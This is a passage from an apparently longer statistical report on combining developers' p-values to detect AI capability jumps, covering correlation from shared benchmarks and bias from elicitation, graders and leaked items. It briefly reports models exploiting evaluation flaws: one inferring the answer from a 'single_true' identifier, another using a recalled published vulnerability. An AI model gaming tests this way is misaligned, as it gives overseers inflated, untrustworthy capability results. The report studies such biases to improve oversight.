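Theory for very large samples also favours Fisher's rule. As the benchmarks grow, the joint p-value shrinks exponentially, and in 1973 Ramon Littell and Leroy Folks proved that no rule makes it shrink faster than Fisher's. For normal z-scores, Fisher's rate is proportional to the sum of the squared signals, and Stouffer's to the squared sum of the signals, divided by *N*. These two quantities are equal when all the signals are equal, but with signals of 4, 0, 0 and 0 they are 16 for Fisher's rule and 4 for Stouffer's.

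*On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (Fang, Chang and Tseng, 2022) extended this theory to cases where some tests have no signal, and included simulations with 10 to 80 p-values. Fisher's rule was the most powerful when more than half of the tests had a signal. Modified versions that concentrate on the smallest p-values did better when fewer than about 30% of the tests had one. However, the simulations used two-sided p-values, which discard the direction of each result and so put Stouffer's rule at a disadvantage it would not have in a one-sided test for capability gains.

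The margin causes a further problem because the true gain of a developer with no jump will often be well below it. If that gain is 5 points, the margin is 15 and the standard error is 4, a typical p-value is 0.994. Suppose three other developers each report 0.01. Stouffer's rule gives a joint p-value of about 0.00003 for those three alone and 0.013 when the fourth developer is included. For the same four p-values, Fisher's rule gives 0.0005 and Edgington's gives 0.046.

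This can greatly reduce power. If one developer's signal is 4 and the other three are each 1 standard error below the margin, the power of Stouffer's rule drops from 64% to 13%. Fisher's stays above 74%, because the strong p-value is usually small enough to cause a rejection on its own.

The power lost by combining p-values instead of pooling data also depends on how many capabilities each p-value covers. In *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies*, Vuursteen, van der Vaart and colleagues (2023) analysed tests that look for a change in any of many quantities at once. If there are many quantities and relatively few studies, pooling the data of *m* studies makes the smallest detectable squared effect about *m* times smaller than in a single study. Combining one summary number per study makes it only about √*m* times smaller, up to constant factors. With four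 developers, the smallest detectable squared effect would therefore shrink by a factor of about two instead of four. Using a separate p-value for each capability avoids most of this loss, but the coordinator must then account for running several joint tests.

### The evidence from disease surveillance

The federated surveillance study by Lyu and colleagues is the closest test of the whole procedure on real data. Its null hypothesis, that the rate of new cases has risen by no more than 30% since a baseline period, also includes a margin.

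The study treats case counts as Poisson, the usual model for events that occur independently at a given rate. If the baseline lasts *ℓ* weeks and the rate in the test week is exactly 1.3 times the baseline rate, each case in the combined period has a probability of 1.3/(1.3 + *ℓ*) of falling in the test week. The p-value is the binomial probability of at least as many test-week cases as the hospital saw, given the combined total. For example, if a hospital had 40 cases over four baseline weeks and 20 in the test week, its weekly rate doubled. But each of the 60 cases would have had a 24.5% chance of falling in the test week if the true rate had risen by a factor of 1.3, so the p-value is 0.079, which is too high for the hospital to declare a surge from its own data alone.

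The researchers first simulated 200 cases split evenly between two or eight sites. Stouffer's rule had almost the same power as a test on the pooled counts, and the other rules had less. They then used two sets of COVID-19 data from the United States:

- **Hospital patients.** Weekly counts from 769 hospitals in 286 metropolitan areas, from July 2020 to March 2023. The counts were fairly large, and each area had few sites.
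- **Insurance claims.** Daily counts from 427 counties in 39 states, from August 2020 to July 2022. The counts were smaller and spread over more sites.

The researchers called a surge "true" if the same test detected it in the pooled counts at the 0.05 level. A combined alert counted as correct if it came between one week before and two weeks after a true surge. The researchers set each method's threshold so that 90% of its alerts were correct (a *precision* of 0.90), then compared the methods by *recall*, the share of true surges that each one caught.

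| Method | Recall, hospital patients | Recall, insurance claims |
|---|---|---|
| Largest site alone | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Fisher | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Stouffer | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Fisher, weighted | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Stouffer, weighted | 0.99 | 0.84 |

Every combination detected more surges than the largest site alone, although Stouffer's unweighted rule detected only slightly more on the claims data. Stouffer's rule worked best where a few sites had large counts, and Fisher's rule worked best where many sites of unequal size had small counts. Lyu and colleagues attribute this partly to the normal approximation behind Stouffer's rule, which is poor for small counts. They did not test Edgington's rule.

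Weights improved both rules on both datasets. For Stouffer's rule, each site's weight was the square root of its share of all cases. For Fisher's, the researchers used a method from Yoon and colleagues that divides the 2*N* degrees of freedom among the sites in proportion to their size, instead of giving each site two. On the claims data, Stouffer's rule still did clearly better with weights estimated only every 12 weeks than with equal weights.

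A correction for whole-number counts raised the recall of weighted Stouffer on the claims data from 0.84 to 0.90. It offsets the conservatism of exact tests, which builds up when a coordinator combines many p-values. In the earlier example of five developers with 20 items each, the correction adds 0.4 to Stouffer's *Z* and lowers the joint p-value from 0.006 to 0.0019, almost the same as the 0.0018 from pooling. The coordinator only needs to know how many items each developer used, but the corrected p-value is an approximation and lacks the guarantee that exact p-values provide.

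### What carries over to AI developers

The same form of test applies to capability jumps, because a jump, like a surge, is a rise by more than a fixed margin. Weights should also be useful, since the dangerous-capability suites described earlier range from 22 to 226 challenges.

AI testing differs from hospital monitoring, however, in ways that affect the choice of rule. Hospitals in one city measure the same epidemic, so their counts often rise together, which favours Stouffer's rule. AI developers train separate models, and capability may jump in only one of them. Solved items on different benchmarks also don't add up to a meaningful total as patients at different hospitals do, so they lack the pooled test for comparison and the clear basis for weights that the hospital researchers had.

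The researchers could also set their thresholds using known surges, which averaged about 16 per metropolitan area and 20 per state. A coordinator of AI tests would have only a few releases a year and no pooled answer to check against, so it would have to rely on the null distributions derived above, which assume independence.

Lyu and colleagues warn that their own data are not independent. When the number of patients in a region is fixed, one more at one hospital means one fewer at the others, so the counts are negatively correlated. Competition between institutions can have the same effect. They consider Fisher's rule better suited to negatively correlated data. Negative correlation makes the sum of the z-scores vary less than Stouffer's formula assumes, so false alarms are rarer. AI developers are more likely to have the opposite problem, positive correlation.

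## How shared benchmarks and elicitation pipelines make results move together

Two AI developers that never exchange data can still get correlated test results, because they often use the same test items, grading software and elicitation methods. A coordinator can correct for the correlation that shared items can create between p-values. However, a shared flaw in the tests can make every p-value too low, which no combination rule can correct.

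### What counts as random

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses Miller's breakdown of a model's score on one question into two parts. The first is the model's average score on that question over many attempts. The second is noise, which arises because the model may answer the same question differently each time. The noise is always random, but the average is random only if the question was drawn at random from a larger population of questions.

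If the benchmark is fixed and the null hypothesis concerns only its items, the only chance variation comes from the models' sampling. Each developer runs its own model separately, so the noise in one test doesn't affect the other, and the p-values are independent even if both tests use exactly the same items. The p-values can be combined without correcting for correlation, but the conclusion applies only to that benchmark.

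A coordinator usually wants to know something broader, such as whether models have become better at exploiting software flaws in general. The benchmark's items are then a sample from a wider population of tasks, and a different sample would have given each developer a somewhat different gain. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually many items that suit the latest models, it inflates the measured gain for every developer that uses it.

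Both views appear in the data from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), which contain 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi problems (questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities). On any given question, the errors of separate attempts by the same model were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03, depending on the model). But across questions, errors were correlated at 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for two answers from different models. The models had not communicated, but they tended to go wrong on the same questions.

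The rest of this section treats the items as a sample, as the clustered z-score does, because sharing them matters only in that case.

### How much correlation shared items create

Suppose developer A tests its models on *n*₁ items and developer B tests its models on *n*₂, with *m* items in common. On each item, a developer's gain is its new model's score minus its old model's. Let the gains have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ across items, and let *r* be the correlation between the two developers' gains on a shared item. Assume that different items are independent draws.

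1. The standard errors of the two average gains are σ₁/√*n*₁ and σ₂/√*n*₂.
2. The covariance of the two averages adds up the covariances of all *n*₁ × *n*₂ pairs of items, one from each developer, and divides the total by *n*₁*n*₂. Only the *m* pairs in which both developers have the same item contribute, and each contributes *r*σ₁σ₂. The covariance is therefore *mr*σ₁σ₂/(*n*₁*n*₂).
3. Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard errors gives the correlation:

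correlation of the z-scores = *r* × *m* / √(*n*₁*n*₂)

The local test subtracts the margin and divides by the standard error, which leaves this correlation essentially unchanged. If each developer tests 200 items, 120 of them shared, and *r* is 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 × 120/200, or 0.3. If both use the same benchmark, the correlation is *r*.

For example, two developers might test on the same 100 items, and each one's new model might solve 20 that its old model failed, without losing any. If the gains were unrelated, about 4 of the newly solved items would be the same for both developers, whereas if the gains had a correlation (*r*) of 0.5, 12 would be the same.

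Adding private questions reduces the correlation only slowly. If one developer uses a shared test of 322 questions and another uses the same test plus 156 questions of its own, the correlation is still 0.82 times *r*. To remove the correlation entirely, the coordinator would have to assign each developer a separate set of questions.

The value of *r* also rises with the number of times each model attempts an item, because averaging over attempts removes noise that the developers don't share. In the Fermi data, errors on single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 by measures that limit the influence of extreme questions, and 0.83 without such limits. An estimate of *r* based on one attempt per item would therefore be too low for a test that averages ten.

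The formula assumes that different items are unrelated, which may be wrong. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and another benchmark, ExploitGym, has 181 V8 targets among its 869 items. Suppose one developer uses the 41 flaws and another uses the 181 targets, with no item in common. If the gains on any two V8 items have a correlation of just 0.05, within or across the two sets, the two average gains have a correlation of about 0.79. The small correlations add up over the 7,421 pairs of items across the two sets. This calculation applies if the items are meant to represent software flaws of all kinds. If the question is only about V8, whatever the V8 items have in common is part of the true gain.

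### Which evaluations developers share

Public documents from 2026 show how much the leading companies' tests overlap. The table draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, and reports by outside evaluators, including AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and several by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

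| Evaluation | Items | Developers whose models took it | Known differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 V8 flaws | Anthropic, OpenAI | Different ways of scoring repeated attempts |
| ExploitGym | 869 known software flaws | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic limits time, OpenAI limits tokens |
| CyScenarioBench | Multi-stage cyberattacks | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic ran 9 scenarios, Irregular ran 10 on OpenAI's models |
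| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Anthropic reports its best snapshot, OpenAI adds a score adjusted for refusals |
| AISI cyber ranges | 3 simulated networks | Anthropic, OpenAI | Same evaluator |
| METR time horizons | Software tasks of varying length | Anthropic, OpenAI | Same evaluator |

Besides using the same tests, the companies share test development and outside evaluators. Academics at Berkeley led the development of ExploitGym, with help from researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI reported that an AISI exercise on simulated networks, begun on July 25, 2026, included its GPT-5.6 Sol and another lab's models. SecureBio compared OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on the same virology questions.

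The cyber ranges are an extreme case of overlap. Each is a simulated network that a model must break into step by step. On a 32-step range called The Last Ones, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Claude Opus 5 later succeeded in 8 of 10. Ten attempts show a good deal about how a model handles this network, but when it is used to represent company networks in general, it counts as a single test item shared by every developer.

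Developers that report the same benchmark may not have used the same items. Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on the virus-shell prediction test mentioned earlier, which Dyno Therapeutics developed. Anthropic gave its models 1,000 unpublished sequences and no labelled examples from that set. OpenAI gave its models 5,000 labelled sequences and asked for predictions on 1,100 others. The two tests may share few items or none. The coordinator needs to know which items each developer used, and in which version.

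### What is known about *r*

The best evidence so far concerns models' errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

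Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. In the researchers' regression for Helm, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. This matters for a joint test because the models in it would be among the most capable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found GPT and Claude models choosing the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, in an exploratory check of two smaller pairs of models.

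These figures show that models make similar mistakes, but not how often two models fail the same questions. The Fermi study comes closer because it measured the size and direction of each model's error on every question. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong answers in the key, too few to be the main explanation for the correlation. But the models were small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and estimating quantities is a very different task from breaking into software.

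None of these studies measured correlations between gains, which could be much lower because subtracting the old model's score cancels shared difficulty. For example, suppose that every model's scores have the same variance across items and that the scores of any two models, old or new, from either developer, have a correlation of 0.6. The two developers' gains are then uncorrelated.

Gains are correlated only if models of the same generation resemble each other more than models of different generations do. Suppose the correlation between each developer's new model and the other's old one is 0.5, and all other correlations are 0.6. In units of one score's variance, the covariance of the gains is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the variance of each gain is 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The correlation between the gains, *r*, is therefore 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If each developer instead tested its new model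 against a fixed threshold, *r* would be 0.6, because no old model's score would be subtracted.

There is some reason to expect a positive *r*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI researchers' tests of successive OpenAI and Anthropic models on the same tasks. Newer models reliably solved a larger share of the tasks on all six benchmarks. On three of them, including a set of 71 hacking tasks, the increase was significantly greater on harder tasks. If both companies' new models are starting to solve tasks in the same range of difficulty, the tasks they newly solve will tend to overlap. But the analysis combined the two companies' models, so it doesn't give a value for *r*.

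AISI could estimate *r* from the same data, which include five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks by each of ten models from the two companies. For each company, it could calculate the gain on every task between two successive models, then correlate the two companies' gains across tasks. The estimate would be rough, because with 71 tasks an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.66. Until someone does this for dangerous-capability tests, any value of *r*, including the 0.5 used above, is an assumption.

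### Why shared bias is a different problem

Correlation between tests makes the combined p-value wrong but leaves each developer's own p-value valid, whereas bias makes the individual p-values invalid. If a new scaffold, a lenient grader or leaked test items raise a new model's score, that model's p-value will be too low even before it is combined with others.

Combining the p-values then makes matters worse. Suppose that every developer's true gain equals the margin, that their tests are independent, and that a flaw adds 0.5 to each z-score. One developer's false-alarm rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 − 0.5, which is about 13%. With *N* developers, Stouffer's rule adds the *N* biases and divides by √*N*, so the combined score has a bias of 0.5 × √*N*:

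| Developers | Bias in Stouffer's *Z* | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 26% |
| 9 | 1.5 | 44% |

More items don't help either, because they shrink the standard error without shrinking the bias. A bias of 0.5 standard errors is 2 percentage points on a test like FrontierCyber, where the standard error of the gain was 4 points. On a benchmark of 869 items with success rates near 30%, the unpaired standard error is about 2.2 points, so the same 2 points would be a bias of 0.9 standard errors. The false-alarm rate would be 23% for one developer and 57% for four.

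The shift can raise the false-alarm rate even if it averages zero. Suppose it adds 0.5 to every z-score in half of all release rounds and subtracts 0.5 in the other half. The false-alarm rate is then 7% for one developer and 13% for four, because the upward shifts add more false alarms than the downward shifts prevent.

No combination rule can correct for this bias, because the p-values of biased tests with no jump look just like those of sound tests with a small jump. One very cautious rule for four developers rejects the global null only if the smallest p-value is at or below 0.05/4. If each p-value is valid, this keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% however the tests are correlated. But if four otherwise independent tests each have a bias of 0.5, the rate rises to 15%.

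The bias has to be accounted for in the local test. If the developer and the coordinator can agree on an upper limit for the bias, they can add it to the margin, which makes the p-value valid again but reduces the test's power. For GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, adding 2 points to a 15-point margin would raise the p-value from 0.023 to 0.067.

A shared downward bias causes missed jumps instead. If four developers' true gains are each one standard error above the margin, Stouffer's rule has 64% power. If weak elicitation of the new models lowers every z-score by 0.5, power falls to 26%.

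### How elicitation, grading and leaks have changed scores

Published cases show that biases can be much larger than half a standard error. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that if a claim about a model's capabilities omits how the testers elicited them, it is really a claim about "a testing configuration".

**Compute budgets and attempts.** McFadyen and colleagues tested the same models with different compute budgets. On 12 problems from FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. A developer that gave only its new model the larger budget could therefore exceed a 10-point margin without any improvement in the model. The effect was much smaller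 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that already allows large budgets, where nearly doubling the limit added only 0.3 points.

Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. The gain also depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it didn't.

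Differences between companies' pipelines can also be much larger than differences between models. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable, but the two pipelines' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Google DeepMind raised its score on another AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts.

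OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro could not accurately trace a crash to the flaw that caused it, so it replaced the grader and told the benchmark's maintainer about the problem. Anyone else who used the public grader would have had the same errors in their results. In Anthropic's ExploitGym runs, the model under test also judges whether its own exploit used the intended flaw, so the old and new models have different graders.

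Kim and colleagues studied models that grade other models by comparing the answers with their own. Such a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Graders therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Using the same grader for an old and a new model would understate the improvement if the new model were more accurate than the grader. Changing graders between the two could show an improvement where there was none.

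Test items that leak into training data are likely to affect all developers together, because each new generation of models trains on more recent text, which may include more discussion of old vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, then recalled a different published one and used that. Tests can also contain clues. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, some interim versions of its models inferred from an identifier containing "single_true" that only one of five candidates was correct.

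OpenAI reports a second, deliberately cautious score for its biology tests that counts refusals as correct answers. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63% to 90%. The company attributes most of the very large increases in some of its biology scores to safety training, which made the model refuse more often. If several developers used such scores while making their models more likely to refuse, all their models could appear to have become much more capable.

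Anthropic reports the highest score among several snapshots of a model on its biology tests, to estimate the upper limit of the model's ability. This is sensible for judging risk, but it biases a comparison with an older model that had fewer snapshots. If a developer compares the best of three equally capable snapshots of its new model with a single snapshot of the old one, and the scores are independent, the z-score is biased by about 0.6 on average.

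Tests that compare models with a fixed human threshold can share a bias through that threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both base their thresholds for the virology test on the same study of 36 virologists. Anthropic uses the experts' average score, 22.1%, and OpenAI uses its estimate of the 80th percentile, about 31%. If those 36 were weaker than virologists in general, both thresholds are too low.

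### Checking for shared bias

The most useful check is to run the old model in the new pipeline, as the local test already requires. Suppose the old model scored 30% in the old pipeline and the new model scores 50% in the new one, an apparent gain of 20 points. If the old model scores 42% in the new pipeline, 12 of those points came from the pipeline and 8 from the model.

SecureBio's results show how much the baseline can matter. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the model a score of 68% on World-Class Bio, a test of rare specialist knowledge, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. An earlier SecureBio report gave a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 a score of 53%, which would make the gain 15 points. Changes in the model, its refusals or the testing software could all explain why the two GPT-5.5 scores differ.

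Rerunning the old model still leaves the choice of budget open. Newer models often make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models in AISI's study stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. So a jump may appear with a large budget but not with a small one, and both results can be right. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range. To get a single p-value, the developer and the coordinator would have to choose one budget in advance.

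A rerun does not reveal leaks either, because the leaked information is in the new model. Detecting them requires **control tasks**, for which the developer knows what a sound test should show. One example is a task with no solution, where any recorded success must be a grading error. Another is a set of items published after the new model's training data ends. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's cutoff. Astra still took full control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so leaked vulnerabilities cannot account for the whole improvement.

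Comparing the gains on old and fresh items will detect only large leaks. If each gain has a standard error of 4 points and leaks inflate the gain on the old items by 12 points, the difference would be significant about 68% of the time. An inflation of 2 points is enough to cause the false-alarm rates in the first table above on bias, but the difference would then be significant only about 10% of the time. Basing the p-value on the fresh items alone is safer when there are enough of them.

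The third check is to **regrade a sample**. Someone who doesn't know which model produced each answer should review a random selection of both models' successes and failures. Wrongly passing the new model's answers or wrongly failing the old model's inflates the gain. Kim and colleagues advise checking every combination of model and grader against correct answers, because a grader's errors depend on the model it is grading.

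The sample also bounds the remaining bias. If a reviewer checks 100 of the new model's recorded successes and finds no mistakes, the true share of mistakes is below 3% with 95% confidence. For a model that scores 40%, wrongly credited successes could then add at most about 1.2 percentage points to the score, and the developer can add that amount to the margin.

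## False-alarm rates of the three rules when tests are correlated

If a coordinator aims for a false-alarm rate of 5% but ignores positive correlation between four developers' tests, the actual rate will be higher. If each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.3, the rate is about 9% to 13%, depending on the rule. If the tests are perfectly correlated, it is between 14% and 26%.

The table gives the true false-alarm rate when every gain exactly equals the margin, which is when false alarms are most common.

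| How the four tests are related | Fisher | Stouffer | Edgington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of exact opposites | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Correlation 0.1 | 7% | 7.5% | 8% |
| Correlation 0.3 | 9% | 11.6% | 13% |
| Correlation 0.5 | 11% | 14.9% | 17% |
| Perfect correlation | 14.4% | 20.5% | 26.2% |
| Worst possible dependence | 38.3% | at most 48.5% | 52.3% |

The rows for correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 assume that the z-scores are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them is normal. In those rows, Stouffer's figures are exact, but Fisher's and Edgington's are approximations that could be off by about a percentage point. The approximations replace the true distribution of each statistic with a simpler one that has the same mean and variance.

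### Stouffer's rule with a common correlation

Each of the *N* z-scores that Stouffer's rule adds has a variance of 1. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, each of the *N*(*N*−1) ordered pairs adds ρ to the variance of the total, which is therefore *N* + *N*(*N*−1)ρ. Dividing the total by √*N*, as the rule does, divides the variance by *N*:

variance of *Z* = 1 + (*N*−1)ρ

The rule assumes that this variance is 1 and rejects the global null when *Z* is at least 1.645. If the z-scores are jointly normal, the true false-alarm rate is the probability that a standard normal variable is at least

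1.645 / √(1 + (*N*−1)ρ)

For four developers and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1.9 and the effective cutoff falls from 1.645 to 1.19, so the false-alarm rate is 11.6%. This is the same correlation as in the earlier example, where two developers share 120 of their 200 items.

If the correlations differ between pairs, the formula still holds with ρ as their average. For example, if only two of the four developers share a benchmark, and that pair has a correlation of 0.5 while the other five pairs have none, the average is 0.083 and the false-alarm rate is 7.1%. If the weights are unequal but every pair has the same correlation, *N* is replaced by the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Giving one developer twice the weight of each of the other three reduces this value from 4 to 3.57, which lowers the false-alarm rate at a correlation of 0.3 from 11.6%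 to 10.8%.

A stricter significance level lowers the false-alarm rate but increases the relative error. At the same correlation of 0.3, a nominal rate of 1% becomes 4.6%, and a nominal rate of 0.1% becomes 1.2%, which is twelve times as high.

The inflation matters less if the true gains are well below the margin. If all four gains are half a standard error below it, *Z* is lower by 1 on average, and the false-alarm rate at a correlation of 0.3 is under 3%. But the coordinator can't rely on this, because it doesn't know how far below the margin they are.

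### Why more developers make the problem worse

Each z-score can be split into a part that all the developers share, such as the luck of which items are on the benchmark, and a part that belongs to one developer alone. Averaging over more developers cancels more of the separate parts, but none of the shared part. Stouffer's rule treats all the noise as separate, so its error grows with every developer who joins:

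| Developers | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 11.6% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 19.6% | 24.2% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 26.3% | 30.6% |

With any fixed positive correlation, the false-alarm rate approaches 50% as the number of developers increases. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to detect on a benchmark of a hundred items, more than doubles it with ten developers.

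The other two rules have the same weakness. For ten perfectly correlated tests, the false-alarm rate is 21% with Fisher's rule, 30% with Stouffer's and 35% with Edgington's. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, simulated 50 and 200 jointly normal tests at a nominal level of 1% and found that the false-alarm rate of Fisher's rule rose rapidly with the correlation. Their formula for the rule's cutoff implies a rate of 26% for 50 perfectly correlated tests and 31% for 200.

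### Why Edgington's rule is the most exposed

If the tests are perfectly correlated, all four developers report the same p-value. Since that p-value is uniform between 0 and 1 when the gains equal the margin, the false-alarm rate is simply the highest shared p-value at which the rule still rejects:

- **Fisher.** The statistic is −8 ln *p*, and the cutoff for a chi-squared variable with 8 degrees of freedom is 15.51. The rule rejects when *p* is at most *e*^(−15.51/8), or 0.144.
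- **Stouffer.** Four equal z-scores give *Z* = 4*z*/2 = 2*z*. The rule rejects when *z* is at least 0.822, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.205.
- **Edgington.** The sum is 4*p*, and the joint p-value is 0.05 when the sum is 1.047. The rule rejects when *p* is at most 0.262.

The rules applied these same cutoffs to four equal p-values earlier, when a high cutoff looked like an advantage. Edgington's rule gave the lowest joint p-value for the four weak signals of Example A because four independent tests would rarely all produce fairly low p-values by chance. Correlated tests do this much more often, so Edgington's rule, which gives such agreement the most weight, makes the most false alarms.

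Fisher's rule depends more on the smallest p-values. Correlation does not make a given developer more likely to report a very small p-value, so it inflates Fisher's false-alarm rate less. But at 14.4%, Fisher's rate is still nearly three times the nominal rate.

### The worst case

Perfect correlation is not the worst possibility. Vovk and Wang (2018), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, worked out how far the average of several p-values can mislead when nothing is known about their dependence. For Edgington's rule, which depends only on the sum, the argument is short:

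1. Suppose the rule raises a false alarm with probability *a*. Each p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. Its mean over the occasions when there is a false alarm is lowest if those are the occasions when it falls between 0 and *a*, so that mean is at least *a*/2.
2. The same must then be true of the average of the four p-values.
3. Edgington's rule rejects only if the average is at most 1.047/4, or 0.262. So *a*/2 can't exceed 0.262, and *a* can't exceed 0.523.

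The false-alarm rate can reach this limit. Suppose that with probability 0.523, two developers report the same number *U*, drawn at random between 0 and 0.523, and the other two report 0.523 − *U*. The four p-values then add up to 1.047, so the rule rejects every time. The rest of the time, all four report numbers between 0.523 and 1. Each developer's p-value is valid on its own, but the joint test raises a false alarm 52.3% of the time.

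The same argument works for the other rules with logarithms or z-scores in place of the p-values. Fisher's rule rejects when the geometric mean of the p-values is at most 0.144. For a large number of tests, the worst-case false-alarm rate is *e* (about 2.718) times the cutoff. Vovk and Wang calculated that the exact multiplier for four tests is 97.8% of *e*, or 2.658, which gives a rate of 38.3%. For Stouffer's rule, their general theorem gives an upper limit of 48.5%. The actual maximum is slightly lower because z-scores are unbounded, and the other tests' z-scores can't always offset an extremely high one. Chen and colleagues give an exact worst-case formula for another rule, and the equivalent calculation for normal z-scores puts the maximum less than 0.1 percentage points below the limit.

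The worst-case false-alarm rate also rises with the number of tests. Chen and colleagues' figures imply that Fisher's rule has a worst-case rate of 70% for 50 tests at a nominal level of 1%.

A shared benchmark is very unlikely to produce anything like the arrangement above, where the p-values are low together but offset each other exactly. The worst case is still useful to know because a coordinator that knows only that each p-value is valid can't guarantee a lower false-alarm rate. Multiplying the averages by Vovk and Wang's constants makes them valid under arbitrary dependence but reduces their power.

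### Why normal z-scores are not enough

Stouffer's formula requires the developers' z-scores to be *jointly* normal. On a large benchmark, each z-score is approximately normal, but this does not guarantee joint normality. If the z-scores are only individually normal, the false-alarm rate for four developers could be anything from 0% to about 48%.

Joint normality is a reasonable assumption in the simplest case, where the developers' gains are averages over many independent items, some of them shared. A version of the central limit theorem then makes the averages approximately jointly normal. The assumption can fail if the strength of the correlation changes between rounds of testing. Suppose the four tests are perfectly correlated in 30% of rounds and independent in the other 70%. Each z-score is normal and the overall correlation between any two is 0.3, but Stouffer's false-alarm rate is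 9.7% instead of the 11.6% in the table. At a nominal level of 0.1%, the formula instead underestimates the false-alarm rate, giving 1.2% when the true rate is 1.9%.

A correlation of zero does not guarantee independence either. Gui, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests*, simulated five test statistics from a multivariate t-distribution, which has more extreme values than the normal. Each p-value was correct on its own. At a nominal level of 5%, the false-alarm rate of Fisher's rule was:

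| Correlation | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 11.6% |
| 0.9 | 15.1% |
| 0.99 | 15.9% |

The false-alarm rate of Fisher's rule is too high even at zero correlation because the five statistics share one estimate of the noise. When that estimate is too low, all five move further from zero, some upwards and some downwards, and Fisher's rule reacts more to the very small p-values than to the very large ones. AI developers would each estimate their own standard error, so this problem shouldn't arise, but other shared conditions could have a similar effect.

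Yang and Xue (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing*, treat the accuracy of the individual p-values and the dependence between them as separate problems. In one of their examples, the combined test is wrong even though the statistics are independent, because their tails are much heavier than those of the normal distribution used to calculate the p-values. They also warn that an error in the normal approximation can be small in absolute terms but large compared with a strict significance level. A coordinator that lowers its significance level from 5% to 0.1% therefore needs better approximations as well as a better estimate of the correlation.

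### What is proved and what is only simulated

The figures for perfect correlation and the worst-case limits follow from theorems, as do Stouffer's rates for jointly normal z-scores. For Fisher's rule at moderate correlations, the evidence comes mostly from simulation. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, writes that the rule is "often" anti-conservative under positive dependence, meaning that its false-alarm rate is too high. The cautious wording is justified, because the direction of the error depends on the level. With four perfectly correlated tests and a nominal level of 50%, the false-alarm rate of Fisher's rule would be only 40%. At the low levels that a coordinator would use, however, the simulations agree that the rate is too high:

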